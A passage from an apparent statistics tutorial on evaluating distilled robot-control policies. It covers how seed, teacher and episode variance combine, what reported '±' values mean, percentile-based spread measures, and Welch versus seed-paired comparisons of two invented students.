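Some of these subsets, with 10 to 12 datasets each, put ACT, DT or BCQ clearly in first place. Earlier papers used about as many datasets, so a researcher could pick a benchmark of ordinary size to suit a favourite algorithm. ACT's overall win also hid weaknesses, since BCQ was best at steering through point mazes and DT was best at controlling a simulated hand.

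Aggregates also become harder to compare when their reference scores rise over time, as the best score so far can. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes raising its upper reference scores as stronger models appeared, and warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only under the same references.

### When to leave the scores separate

For two tasks, none of the summaries improves on the table at the start of this section. The median of two scores is their mean. The IQM is worse because climbing scores are lower than walking scores as shares of the ceiling, so it would drop the best walking runs and the worst climbing runs. It is better to report that A earns 4.5% more than B in walking and B earns 5.6% more than A in climbing. Readers can then choose A for flat warehouse floors or B for stairs.

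Most distillation studies of walking robots cover a handful of terrains or skills, so a table with a row for each and a column for each student fits on half a page. An aggregate score becomes useful when there are dozens of tasks and readers have no particular one in mind. Even then, the results of Omi and colleagues are a good reason to print the per-task scores too, so that readers can recalculate the ranking for the tasks they care about.

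## What differs from one training seed to the next?

Student A's five runs earned between 24.9 and 26.4 points on the walking task, although every run used the same design, teacher and reward. The runs differed only by chance, which enters a distillation pipeline at seven points:

| Source | What varies | Does the student's seed control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher training | The teacher's initial weights, exploration and simulated terrain | Only if each seed gets its own teacher |
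| Training data | The states in the teacher's recordings, or the states that the student reaches while the teacher labels them | Not if all students share one recording; yes if the student drives |
| Student's initial weights | The point where the student's training starts | Yes |
| Minibatch order | Which examples go into each small training step | Yes |
| Randomised physics | Friction, body mass and pushes for each simulated robot | Usually, if the simulator uses the same seed |
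| Hardware | The order in which a graphics card adds up numbers | No |
| Evaluation episodes | Commands, terrain and pushes during the test | Often not, because a separate seed can fix them |

Training randomises the simulated physics to prepare the policy for a real robot whose exact properties are unknown. *APEX*, a study of a platform-climbing humanoid, varies static friction between 0.3 and 1.6 and torso mass by up to 1 kg either way, and applies a random push every one to three seconds. The seed determines which values each simulated robot gets, but the ranges are the same for every seed. With thousands of robots in parallel, different seeds probably cover those ranges about equally well.

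Two runs with the same seed can produce different students because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics card splits a sum among many threads, which may finish in a different order each time. The error is tiny, but it can make a foot touch the ground a moment earlier, which can change the rest of the episode and the data the student learns from. Simpler hardware can avoid this. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small networks on a laptop processor, repeated six of the runs, and got exactly the same final weights.

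Seeds can vary different things even within one paper. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) reports means and standard deviations over 20 seeds for policies distilled to control a simulated two-joint arm. In one experiment, the teacher was a hand-written rule and every student trained on the same four arm positions, so the seeds changed only the students' training. The students scored 1.17 ± 0.001 in those positions. In another experiment, the teacher was a trained network and the arm's random starting poses also differed between seeds. The training score was 1.20 ± 0.157. The spread was over a hundred times larger, probably because some starting poses allow higher scores than others.

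### How the sources add up

Suppose researchers train $K$ teachers independently, distil $n$ students from each, and test every student on $m$ episodes. The reward in episode $j$ of student $i$ of teacher $k$ is then

$$G_{kij}=\mu+T_k+S_{ki}+E_{kij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward over endless repetitions of the whole pipeline. $T_k$ is the luck of the teacher, $S_{ki}$ is the luck of the student's training, and $E_{kij}$ is the luck of the episode. Initial weights, minibatch order, randomised physics and hardware all contribute to $S_{ki}$. If the three kinds of luck are independent and have standard deviations $\sigma_T$, $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_E$, the variance of the overall mean is

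$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar G)=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{Kn}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{Knm}$$

Each term of the variance shrinks only with its own number of independent draws, which is $K$ for teachers, $Kn$ for students and $Knm$ for episodes. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured mean and $\mu$.

The walking example uses $\sigma_T=0.8$, $\sigma_S=0.6$ and $\sigma_E=3$ points, with 1,000 episodes per student. These numbers are invented, but 0.6 is also the standard deviation of student A's five seed scores.

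| Design | Teacher term | Student term | Episode term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 teacher, 1 student | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.0090 | 1.00 |
| 1 teacher, 5 students | 0.640 | 0.072 | 0.0018 | 0.84 |
| 1 teacher, 50 students | 0.640 | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 0.80 |
| 5 teachers, 1 student each | 0.128 | 0.072 | 0.0018 | 0.45 |
| 5 teachers, 5 students each | 0.128 | 0.014 | 0.0004 | 0.38 |

Training five students from one teacher gives the same number of seed scores (five) and episodes (5,000) as training five students from five teachers, but the standard error is almost twice as large. Training 45 more students from the same teacher barely reduces the standard error. Spigler's distillation experiments use the better design, with five teachers per task and one student of each kind per teacher.

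A common mistake is to pool the 5,000 episodes and treat them as independent. The standard error then appears to be $3/\sqrt{5{,}000}\approx0.04$, about a twentieth of the true value for one teacher and a tenth for five. All 1,000 episodes of one student are affected by the same random variation in training, so averaging them can't remove it. With a single teacher, the standard error would still be 0.84 even if every student played a million episodes. With five teachers and one student each, testing each student on 100 episodes instead of 1,000 would raise the standard error only from 0.45 to 0.47.

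A study with one frozen teacher can't measure the 0.84 either. If the teacher turned out well by chance, all five students benefit, and the researchers can't tell from the scores. They can calculate a standard error only from the spread between students, which gives about 0.27. That is the right number for predicting how student A's design would score if retrained from the same teacher, but it is too small by a factor of three for a new teacher trained by the same recipe.

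To estimate $\sigma_T$ separately, researchers need at least two teachers with at least two students each. The variance among students of the same teacher estimates $\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2/m$. The variance among the teachers' averages estimates $\sigma_T^2$ plus $1/n$ of that quantity, so subtracting $1/n$ of the first variance from the second gives an estimate of $\sigma_T^2$. This estimate can be negative by chance, and Reveron-Fonseca, who uses the same kind of calculation, reports negative estimates as zero. With only one student per teacher, teacher and student variation can't be separated, but the standard error can still be calculated as the standard deviation of the $K$ seed scores divided by $\sqrt K$.

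Teachers cost computing time, of course. If training a teacher costs $c_T$ and training a student costs $c_S$, and testing is nearly free, the most precise design for a fixed budget has

$$n=\frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_T}\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_S}}$$

students per teacher. In the example, if a teacher costs four times as much as a student, this gives 1.5, so one or two students per teacher is best. Even at 16 times the cost, the answer is only three.

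### More episodes are not more runs

Reveron-Fonseca measured how much of the difference between real training runs is only luck in the test, using two agent designs in a small grid world, one with memory and one without. The agents trained without a teacher, saw only the nearby squares and had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. Each design went through 30 training runs, and each trained agent then played once on each of 64 test maps. Reveron-Fonseca replayed every agent three more times with new random numbers for its choice of actions. The average success rates hardly changed (84.0% and 83.9% for the agents with memory), but individual agents' scores did. Scores from two replays of the same agents correlated at 0.81 with memory and 0.70 without.

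Evaluation noise made up 16% of the between-seed variance for the agents with memory, 37% for those without, and 25% for the gap between the two designs. For the agents with memory, the noise variance of one episode was 0.0778, so averaging over 64 episodes reduces it to 0.0012. Their success rates had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points across seeds, which is a variance of 0.0076, and 0.0012 is 16% of that.

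Repeating the evaluation therefore helped only a little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 percentage points, a study would need 43 seeds per design with one evaluation each, or 36 with three. Even with unlimited evaluation, it would need more than 30. Robot studies often use many more than 64 episodes. If the noise per episode stayed the same, 1,000 episodes would reduce evaluation noise to roughly 1% of the variance for the agents with memory and 4% for the others. In the invented example, evaluation noise is about 2% of the variance between students of one teacher.

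The result was different for yes-or-no verdicts. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run "acquired" the task, defined as a success rate of at least 75% at two consecutive checkpoints during training, with only 32 episodes per checkpoint. Replaying the same checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory, and 76% of the variance in the verdicts was evaluation noise. Detecting a 10-point difference required 93 seeds with one evaluation per checkpoint, but only 46 with three. A distillation study that counts how many of its students "learned to climb stairs" could easily have the same problem.

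The test maps caused more variation than anything else except, in some cases, the noise of single episodes. This variation matters for predicting success on new maps, but not for comparing two designs on the same 64 maps, since both face the same difficulties. For the agents without memory, the choice of maps adds about ±7 percentage points of uncertainty, which extra seeds don't reduce. A frozen teacher also adds uncertainty that training more students doesn't reduce, because they all share that teacher.

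*APEX* compares one distilled student with the specialist teachers it imitated. For each skill, the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the largest contact force, in newtons, over 1,000 parallel simulations. Readers can easily mistake this spread between episodes for a spread between training runs. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the difference and its standard error, assuming the simulations are independent.

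| Skill | Teacher | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb up | 638 ± 479 | 657 ± 324 | 19 ± 18 |
| Climb down | 754 ± 241 | 762 ± 539 | 8 ± 19 |
| Stand up | 632 ± 222 | 680 ± 237 | 48 ± 10 |
| Lie down | 576 ± 125 | 637 ± 124 | 61 ± 6 |

This student hits the ground harder than its teachers when it stands up and lies down, although the paper calls the forces of teacher and student "statistically similar". The ranges overlap, but they show the variation between single episodes, and the means are much more precise.

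The numbers can't show whether distillation causes this, because all 1,000 simulations of a skill run the same trained network. *APEX* doesn't report how many times the teachers or the student were trained, and a second student might be gentler than the teachers. To test the whole method, researchers would have to repeat it several times, each time retraining all six teachers (including those for walking and crawling) and distilling a new student from them.

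The spread between episodes is still useful to anyone who plans to use this particular policy, because it describes how much the impact varies with friction, body mass, pushes and the robot's starting position. When the robot climbs down, the student's average force is almost the same as the teacher's, but its spread is more than twice as wide, so a few of the student's landings are probably much harder and more likely to break hardware.

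Wilhelm and Ventura (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets*, correctly separate variation between training runs from variation between episodes, though they distil a whole task rather than a policy. They compress the task into 64 artificial training examples, from which a new network can learn in a single step. For each simulated body, they repeated the compression five times, averaged 1,000 episodes for each repetition, and calculated the standard deviation across the five averages. On Hopper this gave 2,168 ± 302 points, compared with 1,441 ± 532 for five agents that learned directly from reward.

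The smaller spread may not mean that compression is the more reliable method, though. Each compressed dataset's score was an average over separately trained networks, which partly cancelled out the random differences between them, while each of the five directly trained agents was scored alone. Standard deviations across five repetitions are comparable only if each repetition averages over the same sources of randomness.

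### What a single frozen teacher can hide

A teacher passes on two kinds of error, and only one of them averages out over students. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, separate the two for linear regression, where they can calculate everything exactly. The teacher labels each training example with its own prediction plus random noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{label}}^2$, and the student fits a line to those labels. The student's expected squared error is then

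$$\text{student's error}=\text{teacher's own error}+c\,\sigma_{\text{label}}^2+\text{noise in the test data}$$

where $c$ depends on the training and test inputs. The label noise differs for each student, so it makes students disagree with one another. The teacher's own error is the same for every student.

Cui and Pei distilled 1,000 students at each of several noise levels on a dataset of house prices. The variance between students grew in proportion to the label noise for linear models and faster than that for small neural networks. Averaging $k$ noisy labels from the teacher divides the variance by $k$ for linear models. A student robot policy can easily avoid label noise by learning from the centre of the teacher's action distribution instead of a random draw, but neither method reduces the teacher's own error.

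They also randomly changed the students' initial weights. Changes with a standard deviation of up to 40% of each weight made little difference in small networks, but a small language model was very sensitive to them. They conclude that one distillation run is often enough for small networks with a consistent teacher. This probably doesn't apply to robots, even though walking policies are small networks too, because a robot's error changes the situation it faces next, whereas an error in one predicted house price doesn't affect the next prediction. Cowling's four robot-arm runs, for example, behaved very differently despite having nearly equal errors.

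*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence from image classification on retraining the teacher. Its main experiments used one teacher for all ten students, and a follow-up used a separately trained teacher for each student. Some students used an ordinary loss and others used a "robust" loss that gives extra weight to the classes they recognise worst. Three of the results follow, given as overall accuracy in percent with the standard error over ten students. All three teachers used the ordinary loss.

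| Dataset and student | One teacher for all ten | A new teacher for each |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, robust student | 68.71 ± 0.15 | 64.28 ± 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, robust student with true validation labels | 91.63 ± 0.06 | 91.03 ± 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary student | 74.61 ± 0.15 | 74.60 ± 0.11 |

Wang and colleagues tested 12 combinations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. When they retrained the teacher, the standard error of overall accuracy grew in nine combinations, stayed the same in one and shrank in two.

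The first row gives a rough estimate of $\sigma_T$. Multiplying each standard error by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard deviation of 0.47 points between students of one teacher and 1.30 points when the teachers also differ. The standard deviation due to teachers alone, $\sigma_T$, is therefore about $\sqrt{1.30^2-0.47^2}\approx1.2$ points. By the nested formula, the true standard error of the one-teacher result is also about 1.2 points, eight times the 0.15 in the table.

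However, the two averages in that row differ by 4.4 points, more than three times the estimated spread between teachers, so an unusually good teacher is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another setting may have differed between the two experiments, perhaps the temperature that softens the teacher's predictions, which Wang and colleagues chose using validation data.

Rankings were more stable than scores. The combination of teacher and student losses with the best accuracy on the worst class stayed the same on three of four datasets. On the fourth, the new best combination was not significantly different from the old one. This is encouraging for comparisons between students that share a teacher, such as A and B. A paired comparison is useful here because much of the teacher's luck raises or lowers both scores together and so cancels out of the difference.

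If the teacher suits one student better than the other, that advantage doesn't cancel when they are compared. Suppose design A copies smooth gaits well and design B copies fast corrections well. A teacher that happened to learn a smooth gait would favour A, and another teacher from the same recipe might favour B. Training five more students of each design from the first teacher would only make the misleading result look more certain.

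One frozen teacher is enough for a team that has already chosen its teacher and wants the best student for its robot. A paper that recommends a distillation method to people who will train their own teachers needs results from several teachers. Either way, the paper should report the number of teachers, students per teacher and episodes per student separately, because a result from "five seeds" could have a standard error of 0.84 or 0.45, depending on these numbers.

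## What does a standard deviation across seeds tell you?

Student B's five runs lie further apart than student A's, and the usual measure of such a spread is the sample standard deviation. For $n$ seed scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean $\bar x$, it is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

The divisor is $n-1$ because the scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so dividing by $n$ would make the variance too small on average. A's scores differ from their mean of 25.7 by 0.1, 0.7, −0.8, 0.4 and −0.4. The squares add up to 1.46, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.46/4}\approx0.60$. The same calculation for B gives 1.10.

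A 95% t-interval turns the standard error, $s/\sqrt n$, into a range for the true mean:

$$\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier $t$ is 2.776 for five runs. It would be 1.96 if the true standard deviation were known, but estimating it from five runs adds uncertainty, so the interval has to be wider. Assuming seed scores are normally distributed, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean if researchers repeated the five-run experiment many times.

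| | Student A | Student A, share of ceiling | Student B | Student B, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25.7 | 0.857 | 24.6 | 0.820 |
| Standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.020 | 1.10 | 0.037 |
| Standard error | 0.27 | 0.009 | 0.49 | 0.016 |
| 95% t-interval for the mean | 24.95 to 26.45 | 0.832 to 0.882 | 23.2 to 26.0 | 0.774 to 0.866 |
| 95% range for one new run | 23.9 to 27.5 | 0.795 to 0.918 | 21.2 to 28.0 | 0.708 to 0.932 |

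The last row is $\bar x\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+1/n}$, which allows for both the spread between runs and the uncertainty about the mean. It is more than twice as wide as the interval for the mean. With 500 runs of A's design, the standard error would shrink to about 0.03, but the standard deviation would stay near 0.6. These figures apply only to students of this one teacher.

### What "±" can mean

When a paper reports "25.7 ± 0.6", the 0.6 could be any of several statistics. The table lists six of them for the invented students, assuming 1,000 evaluation episodes per run and a spread of 3 points between episodes within a run.

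| Number after the ± | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, treating all 5,000 episodes as independent | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Standard error over five runs | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval with the multiplier 1.96 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation across runs | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Half-width of a 95% t-interval | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| Standard deviation pooled over episodes and runs | 3.06 | 3.20 |

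The pooled version is the hardest to interpret. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, use it for simulated robots that learn from people's preferences between recorded motions. They trained each method with eight seeds and collected 80 evaluation episodes per seed, ten at each of eight successive checkpoints. They then combined two variances:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2+\sigma_{\text{across}}^2}$$

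$\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$ is the average variance among the 80 episodes of one seed, and $\sigma_{\text{across}}^2$ is the variance of the eight seed means. The formula appears in the supplement, while the caption of the main results table describes the ± only as a standard deviation. On one Hopper dataset their method scored 80.45 ± 48.1, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. That spread could mean that a few seeds failed completely, or that every seed produced a policy that falls in some episodes. In the first case a team could retrain and discard the failures, but in the second, retraining wouldn't help.

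Pooling can also hide a difference between methods. B's scores vary almost twice as much between runs as A's, but the pooled figures of 3.06 and 3.20 are nearly equal because both mostly reflect variation between episodes.

*LRT-Diffusion* (2025) also uses D4RL datasets, but it states that its ± is the standard deviation across seeds alone, so the two papers' error bars measure different quantities. A ± can also describe variation across checkpoints. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns against treating the variation in score between checkpoints of a single run as the variation between runs.

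Even a clearly labelled 95% interval can be too narrow. In *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the interval from the standard deviation, but they calculate it from ten runs with the multiplier 1.96. A t-interval would be 15% wider. Their conclusions held when they used five runs or resampling instead. If scores are normally distributed, an interval calculated with 1.96 contains the true mean about 92% of the time with ten runs, 88% with five and 81% with three.

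Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, advise against reporting standard errors at all, because a band of one standard error on each side of the mean is just a confidence interval with low confidence (63% for five runs). A label such as "mean ± standard deviation across 5 training seeds, 1,000 episodes each" makes clear what the ± value measures.

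### Why the spread matters for a robot

Papers usually report a mean over several students, but a robot runs only one trained network. Suppose the invented robot needs at least 25 points to be useful, and a third invented design, C, has a mean of 25.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A's mean is 0.2 points higher, but if the scores are normally distributed and these estimates are exact, about 12% of A's runs fall below 25 points, compared with 0.6% of C's. A team that can train only once should probably choose C.

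A team that can train five students and keep the best should choose A, because the best of five runs would average about 26.4 points for A and 25.7 for C. A wide spread can therefore help a team that can select among runs, but selection requires a trustworthy test. Testing on real hardware, which the designers of the gear-driven humanoid did to choose their student, takes far longer than testing in simulation. Any fault that the test doesn't reveal can remain in the chosen student.

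### How well a few runs measure the spread

The standard deviation is itself an estimate, and a worse one than the mean. If seed scores are normal, the true standard deviation lies with 95% confidence between

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where $\chi^2_{0.975}$ and $\chi^2_{0.025}$ are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which statistical software provides.

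| Runs | Half-width of the 95% t-interval for the mean, as a multiple of $s$ | 95% range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.88 to 1.2 |

A's true standard deviation could therefore be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.7 points, and B's from 0.66 to 3.2. Five runs each aren't enough to show that A trains more consistently than B, because B's sample standard deviation is only 1.8 times A's and would have to be about 3.1 times as large.

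With few seeds, the standard deviation is more often too low than too high. With three runs from a normal distribution, the sample standard deviation is below the true one 63% of the time, and below half of it 22% of the time. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for robots that must learn without breaking safety limits, reports results for eight algorithms trained with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two of the tasks, reaching with an arm and pushing a block, the 95% interval for the mean was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. Averaged over all tasks, the half-width of the interval fell from about 40% of the mean at three seeds to 22% at five. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% at 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

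Rare failures are an especially dangerous source of spread because a small sample may contain none. Patterson and colleagues describe an experiment with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a small navigation task where about 5% of runs did very badly. Their first ten runs were all good, which happens about 60% of the time. As a result, the estimated mean was too high, the estimated spread was too low, and four of the intervals they calculated missed the true mean. With five runs, the chance of seeing no failure would be 77%.

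### When seed scores are not normal

The ranges in the table above assume a normal distribution. If that assumption is wrong, the formula for the standard deviation's range is unreliable even with more runs. Tanaka and Mahmood checked how often the assumption holds in robot control. They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on 59 simulated tasks, with 100 runs for each combination, or 11,800 runs in total. They scored each run by its average episode reward over all of training, so a run that learned late got a lower score even if it finished well.

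They then applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly come from a normal distribution. Only about 32% of the score distributions passed. The others were mostly lopsided or had two peaks. With 100 runs, the test can detect fairly mild departures from normality, so some of the failures may matter little, but others clearly matter.

On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored close to zero. Those runs fall outside the band within one standard deviation of the mean. In a simplified case where a share $p$ of runs scores 0 and the rest score $x$, the mean is $(1-p)x$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,x$, so the lower end of the band is above 0 whenever $p$ is less than one half. With 30% failures and 800 points for every success, the result would be 560 ± 367. The band would run from 193 to 927, which leaves out every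 failed run, and every run would score at least 240 points away from the mean.

Distilled students may vary less than these policies, which learned from reward alone. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained image classifiers and an object detector 100 times each, and none of those runs collapsed. Distillation resembles that training because the student fits labels from a teacher. But a student's small errors can build up when it controls a robot, and Cowling's four robot-arm runs differed widely.

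### Measuring spread with percentiles

Tanaka and Mahmood propose a measure that doesn't assume any shape, the min-max normalised interpercentile range:

$$\text{IPR-}X=\frac{U^{(50+X/2)}-U^{(50-X/2)}}{M-m}\times100\%$$

$U^{(q)}$ is the $q$-th percentile of the seed scores, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest scores for the task. They recommend $X=90$, the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A wider range would depend on one or two extreme runs, and a narrower one would leave out the failures. They admit that the choice of 90 has no deeper theoretical basis. For the pendulum example above, with scores from 0 to 1,000, IPR-90 is 80%, because the 5th percentile is a failed run and the 95th is a successful one.

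The table compares PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, two methods that plan ahead with a learned model of the task. Each score is an average over the last 100,000 training steps, given as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns cover 48 tasks and the last covers 21.

| Algorithm | Mean | 5th percentile | IPR-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29.9 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| SAC | 32.5 | 25.9 | 25.3 |
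| TD-MPC | 48.1 | 41.6 | 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 48.7 | 38.7 | 17.5 |

TD-MPC2's mean is 0.6 points higher, but TD-MPC's bad runs are better by 2.9 points, so someone who will deploy a single run might well prefer TD-MPC, the older method. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest a rough target of 5% for IPR-90, the highest value in their image experiments, and none of the four algorithms meets it.

Estimating percentiles reliably takes many runs. With 100 runs, the 5th percentile depends on the worst five or six, but with only five runs it lies close to the single worst score. Under the usual interpolation between ranked scores, A's IPR-90 is 1.36 points and B's is 2.46, or about 6% and 10% of the distance from floor to ceiling. If seed scores are normally distributed, an IPR-90 computed from five runs averages only 63% of the true value, and one computed from three runs averages 46%.

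Tanaka and Mahmood reasonably argue that the range from the worst to the best score describes the observed runs more faithfully than a standard deviation does, but it doesn't describe runs that nobody trained. For scores drawn from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next run falls within that range after $n$ runs is $(n-1)/(n+1)$, which is two thirds for five runs and one half for three.

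Patterson and colleagues recommend the tolerance interval, which widens the percentile range to account for sample size. Without assumptions about the distribution, however, it takes 46 runs for the range from worst to best to cover 90% of future runs with 95% confidence, and with five runs the confidence is only 8%.

### How a ceiling squeezes the spread

Scores with a ceiling have less room to vary as their mean approaches it. If the mean is a share $p$ of the ceiling and no score is negative, the standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ of the ceiling. That limit is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.3 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.1 when $p$ is 0.99. For student A the limit is 0.35, far above the actual standard deviation of 0.020, so the ceiling of 30 doesn't explain why A's scores vary so little.

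The achievable optimum is closer, at 26.5 points in the invented example. No policy with the students' sensors can average more than that, and A's best run scored 26.4. The range for a new run in the first table goes up to 27.5, which no such policy can average, so A's scores can't be normally distributed. A averages 0.8 points short of the optimum with a standard deviation of 0.60, and B averages 1.9 points short with a standard deviation of 1.10. The standard deviation is 76% of the average shortfall for A and 58% for B. A's smaller standard deviation may therefore come from its higher scores, and its training may be no more dependable than B's.

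The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where a method that fails every time has almost no spread. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore left 27 of 48 tasks out of their comparison of IPR-90, because on each of those tasks at least one algorithm scored below 200 of 1,000 points even in its 95th-percentile run. An episode limit can also create an artificial floor. In MountainCar, where each step loses a point, Patterson and colleagues found that stopping episodes after 200 steps instead of 10,000 made an algorithm look better and much more consistent, because a stuck car could lose only 200 points.

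However, better methods don't always vary less. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) compares algorithms that learn to reach goals from recorded data. For two of them, settings with higher success rates tended to vary more between seeds, while for a third the opposite held in two environments. This is plausible if some methods are improving from near 0% success and others are approaching 100%. Comparing standard deviations is safest between methods with similar means.

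### Printing every score

The best summary of a few runs is the full list of scores. Five runs that scored 26.0, 26.0, 26.0, 26.0 and 24.6 would be reported as 25.7 ± 0.6, the same as student A, but they suggest a reliable design with an occasional bad run. Readers can also calculate any of the measures above from the list.

*Why2Speak* (2026) measured an effect in three runs for each of two reward designs. The values were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for one design and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the other. The effect in each run was statistically significant on its own, so a paper with only the second run of the first design could have reported a clear effect in the wrong direction.

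The microrobot study by Sun, Zhu and colleagues reports variation both across trials and across test trajectories. It lists five trials with reward terms for smooth, safe motion and five without, and gives each trial's mean and spread over 10,000 test trajectories. In the first test scene, the average change between successive actions was 0.267 to 0.299 with the extra terms and 0.408 to 0.465 without them, so the two groups' means don't overlap. One trial with the extra terms had an ordinary mean of 0.299, but its trajectories varied more than three times as much as those of the other four, a difference that an average over the trials would have obscured.

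Learning curves are also clearer when they show individual runs. A mean line with a shaded band can trace a path that no run followed, so Tanaka and Mahmood draw every run faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Five students' curves fit easily in one plot, so none of them needs highlighting.

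## How do you test whether one student is better than another?

Student A averages 25.7 points and student B 24.6, and their 95% intervals overlap (24.95 to 26.45 for A, 23.2 to 26.0 for B). Overlap is a poor test of whether the difference could be chance, though readers often use it as one. The intervals would separate only if the means were more than 0.75 + 1.37 = 2.12 points apart. An interval for the difference can exclude zero at a much smaller gap, because independent errors in the two means are unlikely to both be large and push the means apart. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, but we can conclude very little from an overlap.

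Other error bars mislead in the opposite direction. For the same ten scores, bars of one standard error (0.27 and 0.49) leave a clear gap between A and B, while bars of one standard deviation (0.60 and 1.10) overlap heavily.

### Two intervals for one difference

A leads by 1.1 points, or 0.037 of the ceiling. The usual way to put an interval around such a lead is Welch's method, which treats all ten runs as independent and lets the two students have different spreads. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend it for reinforcement learning because two algorithms rarely vary equally. The interval is

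$$\bar x_A-\bar x_B\pm t_\nu\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}},\qquad \nu\approx\frac{\left(\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}\right)^2}{\frac{s_A^4}{n_A^2(n_A-1)}+\frac{s_B^4}{n_B^2(n_B-1)}}$$

where $\nu$, the degrees of freedom, determines the multiplier $t_\nu$. For A and B, the standard error of the difference is 0.56 points, $\nu$ is 6.2 and the multiplier is 2.43. The interval runs from −0.3 to 2.5 points, or −0.009 to 0.082 of the ceiling. On this analysis, A could be slightly worse than B.

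Now suppose that run 1 of A and run 1 of B used the same seed, which fixed the terrain, friction and pushes during training and the test episodes afterwards, and that the same holds for runs 2 to 5. The analysis can then start from the five differences:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

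The paired interval is the ordinary t-interval for these five numbers, $1.1\pm2.776\times0.55/\sqrt5$, which gives 0.4 to 1.8 points (0.014 to 0.060 of the ceiling). The lead is still 1.1, but the interval is half as wide and excludes zero.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, writes the gain as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{paired})=\operatorname{Var}(\text{unpaired})-\frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

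For the invented students this is 0.316 − 0.255 = 0.061. The covariance is large because A and B did well and badly in the same runs. Both did worst in run 3, for example, and that shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Sharma's own example is a simulated economy of 100 households in which a government learns a tax policy with or without a basic income. Both versions were trained with the same 22 seeds. Basic income lowered wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, by 0.039. Over the same 44 runs, the interval for the change was −0.097 to 0.018 when unpaired and −0.052 to −0.027 when paired by seed. Sharma suspects that the seed largely decides which of a few tax regimes the learning settles into, and that basic income only shifts the result slightly within that regime.

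### When the pairs are legitimate

You can't tell from the ten scores which runs belong together. Pairing the runs in rank order, best with best, gives an interval of 0.5 to 1.7, while pairing them in reverse order, A's best with B's worst, gives −1.0 to 3.2. Pairing is legitimate only if the matched runs shared something and the researchers chose the pairs before seeing any scores.

The two students in a pair can share a teacher, test episodes and recordings. Sharing a teacher largely cancels the effect of a lucky or unlucky teacher on the difference between their scores, as the section on training seeds explained. If each pair had its own teacher, the illustrative spreads in that section (0.8 points between teachers and 0.6 between students of one teacher) would give the scores in a pair a correlation of 0.64. Sharing test episodes cancels the effect of easy and hard commands, and sharing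 recordings cancels some of the luck in the data.

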